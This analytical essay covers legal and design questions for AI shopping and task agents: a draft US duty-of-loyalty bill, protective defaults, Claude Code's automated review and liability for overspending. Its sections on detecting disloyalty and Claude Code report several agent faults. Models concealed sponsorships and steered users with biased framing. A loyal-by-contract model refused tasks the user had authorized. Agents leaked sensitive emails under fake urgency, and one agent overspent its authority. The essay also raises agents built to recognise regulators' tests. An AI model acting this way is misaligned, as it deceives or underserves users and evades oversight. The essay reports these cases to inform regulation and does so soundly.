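Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a broader bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), on July 21, 2026. The official record lists no other sponsor. The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and there are no reports of further action as of December. Warner's office argues in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards "must behave in a fiduciary-like manner".

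Warner had published a discussion draft in June. Davis Wright Tremaine describes similar duties in the bill as introduced, but the exact wording here comes from the June draft of the U.S. Senate bill. Under that draft, an agent:

- must reasonably protect the user's data and not use it for advertising, profiling or sale;
- must not benefit at the user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations;
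- must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
- must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user if she asks;
- must not pass her authority to another company or its agent without her "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and the recipient must owe her the same duties.

Under the draft, no contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" could waive or limit these duties. Terms that conflict with the duties also do not count when deciding what a user could reasonably expect. For example, a provider whose terms say that its agent favours business partners could not use those terms to argue that users had no reason to expect anything else.

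The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the Act. Providers would have to register before their agents could use the interfaces that large platforms would maintain for them, and the FTC could remove providers that broke the rules. When setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. Users could complain to the FTC, but the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, in which Senator Mark Warner's office summarizes the June draft, mentions no right to sue.

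The draft places the main duties on the agent, which is software. It forbids conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent", but a commission benefits the provider. A court might well interpret the phrase to include the provider. Even then, the provider only has to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and it is responsible for their violations only when there is a "pattern or practice". Placing the duty of loyalty directly on the provider, as the Stanford proposal does, would avoid this problem.

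The draft also defines a covered agent as one that a user authorizes to deal with a large online platform, meaning a service with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. An agent that works only with smaller sites seems to fall outside this definition. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the draft does not address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does.

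The bill leaves open when an agent's actions bind the user and who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. The agent may have breached its duty of care, but the bill does not determine whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider pays. The June draft would have had the FTC lead a working group on fraud, misuse and honest mistakes, but according to Warner's summary, the group's proposals would concern harm to businesses and the government.

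The legal duties would also depend on technical systems that are not ready. Tech Policy Press suggested this was probably why Warner first published the bill as a discussion draft. Genasci Smith and colleagues noted that the draft did not require providers to adopt NIST's standards for delegation, and proposed making adoption a condition of registration.

### Can anyone detect disloyalty?

A duty of loyalty will not deter providers if nobody can tell when they break it. Cheong and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Wu and others examined how 23 language models made commercial recommendations. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Models also promoted payday loans when instructed to in their system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model. They did this by leaving things out and framing the choice in a biased way,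 without outright lies, so a user who checked every sentence for accuracy might have found nothing wrong.

Greenwood tested the opposite case, a model instructed to be loyal. Greenwood gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a contract listing its duties and a file recording what the user had authorized, such as spending limits and approved sellers. The test had 47 scenarios. Seven automated checks covered questions with definite answers, such as whether a seller's payment had influenced the agent's decision, and a language model then judged the whole response.

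| Check | Passed, consumer scenarios | Passed, business scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Was not influenced by a seller's payment | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Gave the user a chance to confirm | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Met its duties overall | 33 of 40 | 7 of 7 |

Only three scenarios tested a conflict of interest, so the perfect score is weak evidence. An agent that gave in to such conflicts half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. The seven failures in the bottom row are more informative. Greenwood reports that the model sometimes refused tasks the user had authorized, to avoid exceeding its authority. An agent that won't book the flight is not much use to the traveller, even if it isn't serving anyone else's interests.

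Wu's study and Greenwood's test used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that an agent's loyalty depends heavily on the instructions its provider gives it. This dependence supports placing the duty on the provider. It also means that testing a model with instructions to be loyal to the user cannot show how it behaves in a product whose provider takes commissions.

A regulator could test the product directly by giving an agent the same set of flights twice and changing only which airline pays the provider. If the agent consistently chose differently over many trials, the payment would be the likely reason. A provider might program its agent to recognize such tests, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests, so the regulator would also need records from real purchases. The June draft requires records of an agent's actions, but these might not include the options it rejected.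 A record of the 450-dollar purchase would look normal if it left out the 425-dollar offer.

Records from many users can reveal a pattern that no single user could see. Imagine that commissions raise the average price by 5 dollars, while prices for similar purchases vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 50 dollars. One customer can't detect the difference. But if a regulator compared 10,000 purchases with commissions and 10,000 without, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be:

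√(50²/10,000 + 50²/10,000) ≈ 0.71 dollars

A 5-dollar difference would be about seven times the standard error, far too large to attribute to chance. The regulator would still have to check that the two groups had bought comparable things.

Few people would sue over a 25-dollar loss, even if they found out about it. But if a million users each lost that much, the total would be 25 million dollars. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore think private lawsuits could not enforce the duty on their own. They would also require companies to tell the FTC about incidents such as serious departures from a user's instructions.

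Counting each user as a separate violation helps with small losses. If a provider gains *g* from each user it steers and has a probability *q* of being caught, a fine of *F* per user makes steering unprofitable when:

*q* × *F* > *g*

If a provider gains 10 dollars per user by breaching the duty and has a 2% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed 500 dollars per user to deter the breach. For a million users, that comes to more than 500 million dollars, which a regulator might hesitate to impose. Better detection would allow smaller fines. At a 50% chance of being caught, any fine above 20 dollars per user would be enough.

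### Who decides what is best for the user?

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the bill as requiring agents to act in users' best interests. This requirement becomes a problem when a user wants something that her agent's provider thinks is bad for her. For example, the Lisbon user might choose a nonrefundable ticket to save 80 euros, knowing that her mother is ill and that she may have to cancel.

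The June draft forbids an agent to cause the user "any reasonably foreseeable harm", and the user cannot waive this rule. The rule, read literally, could stop an agent from buying that ticket even though she understands the risk and has asked for the ticket. But the draft also forbids an agent to act against her directions. A court could reconcile the two rules by deciding that a risk she knowingly chose does not count as harm under the draft. Until a court does, cautious providers might build agents that refuse such requests, and Greenwood's results show that a model can already be too cautious when given a list of duties.

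Davis Wright Tremaine expects that agents acting solely in users' interests might ignore advertising and avoid impulse purchases. Many users would welcome this, but someone who asks for expensive shoes she saw advertised may not be asking for advice. Agency law requires human agents to follow lawful instructions. They can warn the client, but they can't replace her aims with their own idea of what is good for her.

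A duty of loyalty does not need a theory of what is good for the user if it regulates the provider's influence on the agent's choice. The test would be whether the agent would have made the same choice if the seller had paid the provider nothing. An agent could pick the 450-dollar item because it will arrive sooner or because the user prefers that shop, but not because of the provider's deal with the seller. This narrower duty would prohibit the abuse in Riedl and Desai's example and leave the user free to make choices that other people think are foolish.

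A duty of loyalty would not settle conflicts between users, which was one of the difficulties with treating platforms as fiduciaries. If two users of the same service want the last seat on a flight, the provider cannot get it for both. Under the Restatement, an agent who serves several principals needs informed consent from all of them, but a provider with millions of users can't ask them about every conflict. It could give the seat to whoever asked first. It could also keep each user's information separate, so that one user's agent never learns how much another is willing to pay. Users would not get undivided loyalty in the traditional sense, but the provider would not favor whichever user was worth more to it.

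### How consent comes back

Fiduciary law traditionally lets people agree to a conflict of interest. For example, a client who has heard all the important facts can allow her broker to take a commission from the seller. This gives the client some freedom, and it can work when a broker explains one conflict to one client. A provider with millions of users would more likely put the explanation in its terms and treat a click as agreement. The duty would then protect only the few people who read the terms and refused.

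For this reason, Marks argues that companies should not be able to disclaim fiduciary duties through standard terms. The Stanford proposal is less strict and allows a provider to sell data from the agent's work, or use it for advertising or training, if the user gives informed consent. A fiduciary duty doesn't make people more likely to read a consent request, so this exception could bring back most of the problems of notice-and-consent.

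The June draft of the AI AGENT Act closes this gap by forbidding any waiver, but it still requires consent before an agent passes its authority to another company's agent. The Lisbon user's agent could ask a hotel's agent to hold a room without her specific authorization, since the hotel's agent would be dealing with her and not acting for her. Her agent would have to ask her before letting another company's agent choose and book the hotel. Agents can find other agents to help them while they work, so a user might face many such requests and approve them without looking. But a careless approval would do less damage here than elsewhere, because the second agent would have to owe her the same duties as the first.

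A ban on waivers would stop people from knowingly accepting slightly worse purchases in return for a free agent, which some might want to do. Warner's summary would still permit affiliate links (links that earn the provider a commission) as long as the user's interests come first, which leaves some room for free agents. If every seller paid a 3% commission, the provider would earn $13.50 on the $450 item and $12.75 on the $425 one, so it would still have a small incentive to prefer the higher price. An identical flat fee from every seller would remove that incentive.

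Sellers will probably pay lower commissions if the commissions can't buy them an advantage. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees, which some users could not afford. That is a disadvantage, but an agent that steers its users also costs them money. In Riedl and Desai's example, it cost the user 25 dollars on a single purchase.

### Which failures would loyalty repair?

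A duty of loyalty addresses companies' power to design the choice more directly than it addresses the other four failures of notice-and-consent. A provider could still decide which flights to show, but it could not lawfully hide the best one in return for payment from another airline.

The duty would also make unread terms less dangerous, if nobody could waive it. A user who skipped the provider's terms would know that they did not permit the provider to profit at her expense. She might still miss a clause on fees or liability, and the duty would not limit the airline's terms, because the airline owes her no loyalty.

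Harm that can't be seen in any single decision is harder to prevent. The June draft would stop a provider from building advertising profiles from what its agent learns over the years, but it would not stop airlines, hotels and data brokers from combining the information they receive, unless they had also taken on the user's authority.

A duty of loyalty would do little to protect users who misunderstand their agents. Someone who overestimates her agent can lose money even if its provider has no conflict of interest. She might have a claim under the duty of care, but Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no professional standard like those courts use to judge doctors and lawyers. An agent can also reveal private information without any disloyalty by its provider. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive information, such as bank details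 and medical records, after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent.

A duty of loyalty would also do little to reduce the number of approval requests. Users who trusted their provider's motives might need to check fewer purchases, but the Stanford proposal would add confirmations for high-stakes actions, and the AI AGENT Act would add them for passing on authority.

A duty of loyalty would forbid the agent from adding travel insurance to the Lisbon trip to earn its provider a commission. But an agent whose provider earned nothing from the sale might add the same insurance because the user's mother is ill and the ticket is nonrefundable. That agent would be acting for the user's benefit, but the user still might not have asked for the insurance.

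## Would protective default settings work better than consent?

A provider could build its agent to buy only what the user names unless she changes that setting. This default would keep unrequested insurance off the Lisbon trip. Few people read terms or write their own rules, so most users will probably have whatever defaults their provider picked. Unlike consent, a protective default works even for people who never notice it.

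### How strongly defaults affect choices

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, with a total sample of 73,675, that compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. So if 40% of people would turn a setting on themselves, roughly 67% might leave it on when it is the default.

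Defaults clearly worked in 46 of the datasets, had no clear effect in ten and backfired in two. They were more effective when people saw them as advice from whoever designed the choice, or as the status quo.

Defaults are a kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves them all open, and researchers have since challenged the evidence that nudges work. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a large collection of nudge experiments to correct for the tendency to publish successful ones. The estimated average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, which include defaults according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Default Nudges*, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence did not settle whether they had any average effect.

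Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) replies that the near-zero average depends on assuming that effects are spread symmetrically around it, which would mean that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. The same models estimate large differences between nudges, so some nudges probably work well. An average that includes studies of cafeteria portions is weak evidence about a permission setting. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked only at defaults and found no sign that missing studies had inflated their result, though their tests are less reliable when results vary this much. The 27-point figure is a rough guide, and a particular default could do much better or worse.

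A default can also change a setting without much effect on the outcome it is meant to improve. Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions is the best-known success, but Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Smaller than We Thought?* that it raises saving by only 0.6% of income over the long run, after accounting for employees who change jobs, withdraw their savings or opt out of scheduled increases.

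### Why protective defaults slip

In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the law professor Lauren Willis compares pensions with bank overdrafts. In one study, more than 85% of new employees took part in a pension plan that enrolled them automatically, nearly double the earlier rate. American regulators hoped for a similar effect in 2010, when they barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer had agreed to overdraft coverage. A typical fee was $27 on an overdraft of $20, or over 7,000% a year if the customer repays within a week.

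By the end of 2010, 45% of the heaviest overdrafters at a group of large banks had opted out of the default. At the banks where most people opted out, the figure was 66%. These were the customers the regulators most wanted to protect. The banks had telephoned them, shown them the choice on cash machines, and blocked online banking until they clicked yes or no. Yet in a 2012 poll, over 75% of people who had overdrawn said they would rather have a purchase declined than pay a $35 fee.

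Willis concludes that protective defaults fail when a firm opposes them and can reach the customer, and when the customer finds the decision confusing and has no settled preference. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges That Fail*, calls such a firm's efforts "counternudges" and adds that defaults also fail when people already know they want something else.

Firms can also make a protective default inconvenient for users. *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (Willis, 2014) reports that after the Netherlands made "don't track me" the default for websites, most Dutch sites put up "cookie walls" that kept visitors out until they accepted all cookies. The American Do Not Call list fared better. People had to sign up for it, but over 70% of Americans did. The Federal Trade Commission ran the list, and telemarketers needed a person's written consent to call again, so telemarketers had no easy way to talk people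 out of being on it.

An agent's provider resembles the banks in that it designs the settings screen and deals with the user every day. It would want her to change some defaults but not others.

### Five defaults for the Lisbon trip

| Default | What it stops | What it allows | Who would want to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The ticket, the insurance and the note to the host | The search through old mail | The user, almost at once |
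| Ask before irreversible acts | The same three, until she approves them | The search, and anything she approves without looking | The user, as prompts pile up |
| Cap of 200 euros per purchase | A ticket above 200 euros | The search, the note and cheap insurance | The user, and a provider that earns commissions |
| Access that expires after 30 days | Searches of her mail after that | Everything on the trip | Hardly anyone |
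| No reuse of data beyond the task | Training on her friends' letters, or profiling her from them | Everything the agent does for the trip | The provider |

Read-only access blocks the most actions, including booking a flight that a user has asked for. She would have to change the setting before the agent could book it, and if the only alternative were full access, she would end up with no protection. A provider that starts with read-only access should therefore also offer a more limited option, such as permission to buy from one airline.

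The default spending cap suits this trip poorly, since it could delay the flight she wants and allow insurance she doesn't want. Her own limit of 900 euros fits better. A default cap would be more useful to someone who forgot to set a price limit and whose agent was about to buy a business-class ticket.

Expiring access and the ban on reuse would have changed nothing she could see on this trip, so she would have little reason to turn them off. Of the five defaults, expiry would probably stay on the longest, because she can renew access in a moment and the provider loses little. A provider that wants her data has more reason to get the ban on reuse turned off, and it could ask her to "help improve the assistant" after every task until she agreed, much as the banks kept asking about overdrafts.

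### Claude Code stops asking

Claude Code originally asked before it ran commands. Many users left that default without any bank telephoning them. Anthropic reports these figures for June 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt.
- 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run any code, which in practice is much the same.
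- 62% had used a mode that skips permission prompts or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts.

The second item is ambiguous. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the users with rules, about 24% of all active users had a very broad rule. Either way, a strict default interrupted many people so often that they turned it off, which left them with very little protection.

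On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. The review lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. In late October, Anthropic began extending the default to most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Claude Code users who had set a different default kept it. While automated review is on, Claude Code suspends the broadest exceptions users have written, such as permission for Python to run anything.

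Anthropic's tester study found that the check stopped far more planted commands than people did. The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how serious any harm was, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm grade of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatically reviewed ones. The rate was lower in automatically reviewed sessions at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

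These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often its system flagged each kind. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones. The harmful sessions it found would then come to:

- manual approval: 1% × 6.3% = 6.3 per 10,000 sessions
- automated review: 3% × 2.4% = 7.2 per 10,000 sessions

The ranking would reverse if the system flagged automated sessions more than about 2.6 times as often (6.3 ÷ 2.4). Nothing suggests that it did, but the published figures don't rule it out. Anthropic also doesn't describe assigning people at random. Automated review was not yet the default, so the people who used it may have been more experienced or doing less dangerous work.

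The comparison supports replacing prompts that people click through, but Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems. The new default will probably last because it suits both sides. Users get fewer interruptions, and Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes.

### Does staying with a default count as consent?

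A default that withholds a power from an agent until the user grants it, such as reading her mail, does not need her consent, because her rights stay as they were before she installed the agent. A default that lets the agent act without asking does need some authorization, and her silence is weak evidence that she gave it. In the average study of yes-or-no choices, about 27 people in every 100 would have ended up with whichever option the designer preselected. Faden and Beauchamp would not call ending up with an option that way an autonomous authorization, and under European law a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

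Notifying users of a default helps a little. Anthropic shows users a message when automated review becomes their default, and a user who reads it and continues has given some sign that she accepts the default. If she closes the message unread, she hasn't given that sign, so the default adds nothing to whatever authority her instruction gives the agent to do the task.

It is also unclear who should be responsible when a default goes wrong. Willis observes that firms warn users who change a default that they will be responsible for the results. Firefox, for instance, displayed the warning "This might void your warranty!" to people who opened its advanced settings. If users take on responsibility by changing a default, the company that chose it should remain responsible when they leave it alone. The company also knows more about the risk. Anthropic has measured how often its check misses a dangerous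 command, whereas the Lisbon user has no such figure for her agent.

But this rule would give providers a reason to push users to change a safe default and then cite their click as consent. The click should therefore count against a user only if she went looking for the setting, not if the provider kept asking her to change it.

### One refusal for many websites

*Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) describes Global Privacy Control, a signal that a browser sends to every site a person visits as an instruction not to sell or share their personal information. The person turns it on once, and refusal is then their default.

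California has gone furthest in requiring browsers to offer an opt-out signal. *California's Opt Me Out Act* (Mahoney, 2026) explains that every browser must include the signal by January 1, 2027, and that state law already requires businesses to honour it. According to Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025), the setting must be "configurable by a consumer" and easy for a reasonable person to find. The Act does not turn the signal on by default, so people who never open their settings may get no protection.

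The state's privacy regulator is still revising the detailed rules and opened a formal comment period on December 4 (CalPrivacy, 2026). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) treats the signal as a valid refusal for the browser or device and any linked profile, even one without a name. If a customer has separately allowed a shop to sell her data, the shop must still follow the signal but may notify her of the conflict, and that notice could nudge her back toward allowing the sale.

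The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. Websites would have to respect machine-readable signals that give or refuse consent, with an exception for media services. Because the European signal could also give consent, a browser that gave it by default would again treat the user's silence as agreement.

Opt-out signals can also fail. Rijo cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites in which Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases. Cubbins (2026), in *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*, expects the new setting in Google's Chrome browser to appear only where the law requires it. If so, the Act would not help people across the country, a hope raised in The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025). Responsibility is clearer for these signals than for agents.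 IAPP's *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal* reports that browser companies are not liable when a website disregards a signal they send.

If the Lisbon agent works in the user's own browser, the airline's site should receive her refusal. If it works in a remote browser that the provider runs, the site will receive her refusal only if the provider passes it on. A sensible default would be for agents to pass on their users' refusals wherever they run.

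### The five failures again

Protective defaults help most with the number of consent requests people face. One signal can replace hundreds of cookie banners, and automated review replaces most permission prompts. But a default of asking first increases that number, as Claude Code's users found.

Protective defaults also help with harm that people can't see in any single decision. If the agent's access expires and the provider is barred from reusing what it learned, there is less data to combine, so nobody has to foresee what a data broker might infer from five years of travel.

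A default protects people who skip the terms, but only on the matters it covers, so the airline's refund conditions still bind the Lisbon user. Defaults also protect people who misunderstand their agents, but they can create a new misunderstanding. People often take a default as advice, so a user may assume that an automatically reviewed purchase is one she would want, even if the review screens only for danger.

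Defaults do the least to limit companies' power to design the choice, because a company that sets a default is using that power. A legislature can set the default instead, but the overdraft rule shows that this may achieve little while the company still profits from changing people's minds. Willis found that a similar rule for credit cards worked better. Card companies also needed a customer's consent before charging for exceeding the credit limit, but other rules effectively capped those charges at $35 a month. With so little to gain, most companies made little effort to talk customers out of the default.

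## What should be limited whatever the user agrees to?

The $35 cap on over-limit charges applied even if the customer had clicked "yes" to a higher charge. Rules like this are substantive limits, which restrict what a company may do or decide who bears a loss, whatever the user agreed to. Many of the rights they create are also non-waivable, meaning the people they protect cannot sign them away. The duties in the June draft of the AI AGENT Act would be non-waivable too.

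Existing law contains at least four kinds of substantive limit:

| Kind of limit | Example | Effect on an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data | The company may not act on it |
| Term that cannot bind | The EU directive on unfair contract terms | The unfair term drops out and the rest usually stands |
| Right to undo | The EU's 14-day withdrawal period | The user can cancel it |
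| Fixed allocation of losses | The American cap on liability for unauthorized card charges | Someone else bears most of the loss |

These limits interfere with people's choices to different degrees. A ban removes an option from everyone, but a user who is happy with a purchase can ignore her right to cancel it.

### Practices that consent does not make lawful

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use certain subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company cannot defend itself by pointing to a clause in which users agreed to "personalized persuasion". If it breaks the ban, it can be fined up to 35 million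 euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The harm condition makes the ban fairly narrow. An agent that tricks one user into paying 25 euros too much for a hotel has probably not caused her significant harm. The article also covers harm to groups, so a court might add up the losses of a million such users. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, calls the wording comparatively vague and says its application to shopping agents is untested.

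Maryland's privacy law sets a more definite limit. It forbids companies from selling sensitive data, such as health information, biometric data and precise location, even with the person's consent. Companies may collect such data only if it is strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested. If the Lisbon user lived in Maryland and her agent learned from her mail that she was ill, the agent's provider could not sell that fact to an insurer, even if its terms allowed it.

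The ban on selling data can still depend on consent, because the law does not count a disclosure as a sale if the person directed the company to make it. A provider might therefore write "share my details with travel partners" into a suggested instruction and argue that the user had directed the disclosure. The ban will protect people only if courts look at who really wanted the data shared.

### Terms that cannot bind

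The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms applies to consumer contracts whose terms the business wrote in advance. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties at the consumer's expense. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract continues if it can. National courts must raise the issue themselves, even if the consumer does not know about the directive. They generally may not rewrite an unfair term into a milder one, so a company that overreaches can lose the whole clause.

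In *Aziz*, a 2013 case about a Spanish mortgage, the EU's Court of Justice explained how to apply the good-faith test. Even when a consumer has accepted a contract, a court should ask whether a business that dealt fairly with her could reasonably assume that she would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations.

A court might well strike out a term that makes the user responsible for everything the provider's agent does, even when the agent malfunctions, because few people would accept that term in a negotiation without a large discount. But under the directive, courts generally cannot review the price or the main subject of the contract if the business stated them in plain language, so the directive would not help a user who overpaid for a flight.

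AI agents might also weaken this protection by negotiating. The directive covers only terms that the parties have not individually negotiated. If the user's agent haggles with an airline's agent over the refund conditions, the airline could argue that the resulting term was negotiated, so the directive doesn't cover it. The user would then have less protection than someone who accepted the standard terms without reading them. A better rule would count a term as negotiated only if the user herself took part.

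### Rights to undo

Section 10 of the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a person cancel a mistake she made while dealing with someone else's automated system, such as ordering eleven tickets instead of one. She can do this only if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error and she has not benefited from what she received. She must also report the error promptly and return what she received, or destroy it if instructed. The parties cannot contract out of this rule.

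The section was written for people who type their own orders, and it covers errors "made by the individual". If a court treats an AI agent as the user's tool, the agent's mistake may count as the user's own. The tool theory usually works against the user, but here it would help her. However, most airlines show a summary page before payment, and a court could decide that this page gave the agent a chance to correct the error, even though no human saw the page.

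In the EU, consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason, and they cannot waive this right. It would cover a suitcase that the agent ordered for the trip, but unfortunately not most of the trip itself, because the exceptions include passenger transport, hotel rooms for specific dates and travel insurance that lasts less than a month. Sellers of seats and rooms have a good argument for an exception, because they may not find another customer in time.

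Another European right might help the Lisbon user with the insurance. A seller needs a customer's express consent to any charge on top of the main price, and must refund the charge if the seller relied on a pre-ticked box. So if the airline had ticked the insurance box and the agent left it ticked, she could get her money back. If the agent ticked the box itself, she would again have to show that it had no authority to do so.

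American law gives airline ticket buyers more protection. If a customer books a flight to, from or within the United States directly with the airline at least a week before departure, the airline must either let them cancel within 24 hours without a penalty or hold the fare for 24 hours without payment.

A right to undo suits delegation because the user can decide after seeing what her agent did, without having to predict it. She still has to notice in time, and Bird & Bird's *Retail & Consumer* warns that a seller's AI agent could wrongly tell her that the 14 days have passed. Busch suggests a "withdrawal API", a channel through which software could use the right directly. Her agent could then return anything she had not confirmed by the thirteenth day. But sellers would receive more returns and would probably raise their prices.

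### An agent told to spend 900 euros spends 1,400

CBS News reports that Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a technology startup, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford.

A smaller case shows how the law divides such a loss. A user tells her agent to spend up to 900 euros on a trip. It pays 900 euros for a flight and then makes a separate payment of 500 euros for a nonrefundable hotel room that she does not want. She owes the first 900 euros in any case. The table shows how much of the other 500 she might have to pay, treating a dollar as a euro to keep the figures simple:

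| How the agent paid | How the law treats the payment | Her share of the 500 | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American credit card | Unauthorized | Up to 50 | Up to 950 |
| American credit card | Authorized, or within apparent authority | 500 | 1,400 |
| American debit card or bank transfer | Unauthorized, reported within two business days | Up to 50 | Up to 950 |
| American debit card or bank transfer | Unauthorized, reported later | Up to 500 | Up to 1,400 |
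| American debit card or bank transfer | Made by someone she gave access to | 500 | 1,400 |
| European card or transfer | Unauthorized | 0, or up to 50 if someone misused her card or login | 900 to 950 |
| European card or transfer | Unauthorized, but she was grossly negligent | 500 | 1,400 |
| European card or transfer | Authorized | 500 | 1,400 |

The legal maximum is 50 dollars, but many American card issuers charge customers nothing for unauthorized payments. *The Next AI Frontier*, by Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the issuer repays the customer first and may then recover the amount from the merchant, unless the merchant can prove proper authorization. The hotel could therefore lose 500 euros and have an empty room, even though it did nothing wrong.

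The caps apply only to unauthorized payments, so who pays still depends on what the user consented to. The American caps also require that she received no benefit, so they do not apply if she sleeps in the room.

Another European rule might help her. Customers have eight weeks to reclaim some authorized payments that go through the seller, if they did not approve an exact amount and the charge exceeds what they could reasonably have expected. The instruction "up to 900 euros" leaves the exact amount open. But the agent approved exactly 500 euros for the room, and it is unclear whether that approval counts as hers.

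### Why handing over a login is risky

In the United States, Regulation E protects people who pay by debit card or bank transfer. According to an official comment on it, a customer who gives someone, such as a family member or co-worker, access to her account is fully liable if that person exceeds her instructions, until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임* (Song [송], 2026), a Korean report on Citibank's new terms, notes that the comment does not mention AI agents and that nobody seems to have tested it on one.

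The user might reply that the comment does not apply to her agent because software is not a "person", but that could make things worse for her. If no other person made the payment, the bank can say that she made it herself, with a tool. Her best argument might be that she gave the agent access only for certain payments, but the comment seems to reject that argument for human helpers.

She has a better case if a thief made the payment, because under another official comment, a payment is unauthorized if the person who made it obtained her card or login through fraud. Under European rules, sharing a login may breach her agreement with the bank, and the bank may accuse her of gross negligence. The bank would have to prove it, and sharing a login with a widely used assistant might not be enough.

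In autumn 2026, several large American banks tried to settle these questions in their terms. Song reports that if a customer gives an outside agent her Citi login, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorized by her, even if it misunderstands her or exceeds its permission. The same applies to anything a hacker does with a login the agent leaked. Citi accepts no duty to check the agent's actions against her instructions, though its clause makes an exception where the law provides otherwise. Customers do not take on this added liability when they use Citi's own agents. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar change at another bank.

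*New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warned in January that purchases by AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E, so the banks have reason to worry. But they also have commercial reasons to discourage outside agents, which could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) cites an estimate that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost three large banks $47 billion a year.

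The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. The banks can answer that their clauses waive nothing and only record what the customer authorized. If courts accept that, a company can escape a non-waivable limit by writing a broad enough authorization into terms that few people read. Courts should instead ask what the customer told her agent, at least when the bank knows that an agent is involved. Regulators may press the point. *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, December 2026) reports that they are examining whether banks are unfairly trying to hold customers liable.

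### What the bank can see

A bank that wanted to follow the customer's instructions often could not check them. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a discussion at a banking conference that November. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. In the example above, it would see 500 euros going to a hotel in Lisbon but not the 900-euro limit, so it could not tell whether the agent had overspent or the customer had changed her mind about the room.

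The panel also discussed how an agent can get more access to a bank account than a purchase requires. A signed mandate helps with both problems because it limits what the agent can spend and shows the bank what the user approved. Card networks are moving toward similar controls. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce matching limits and keep records.

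A New York enforcement attorney on the panel said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This makes good economic sense because the provider can see both the instruction and the payment, and can change the software. Suppose one booking in 1,000 goes 500 euros over the limit, an average loss of 50 cents per booking. A check costing 10 cents per booking that prevented half of these errors would save 25 cents. The provider has more reason to add this check if it pays for the errors than if users do, and users cannot add it themselves.

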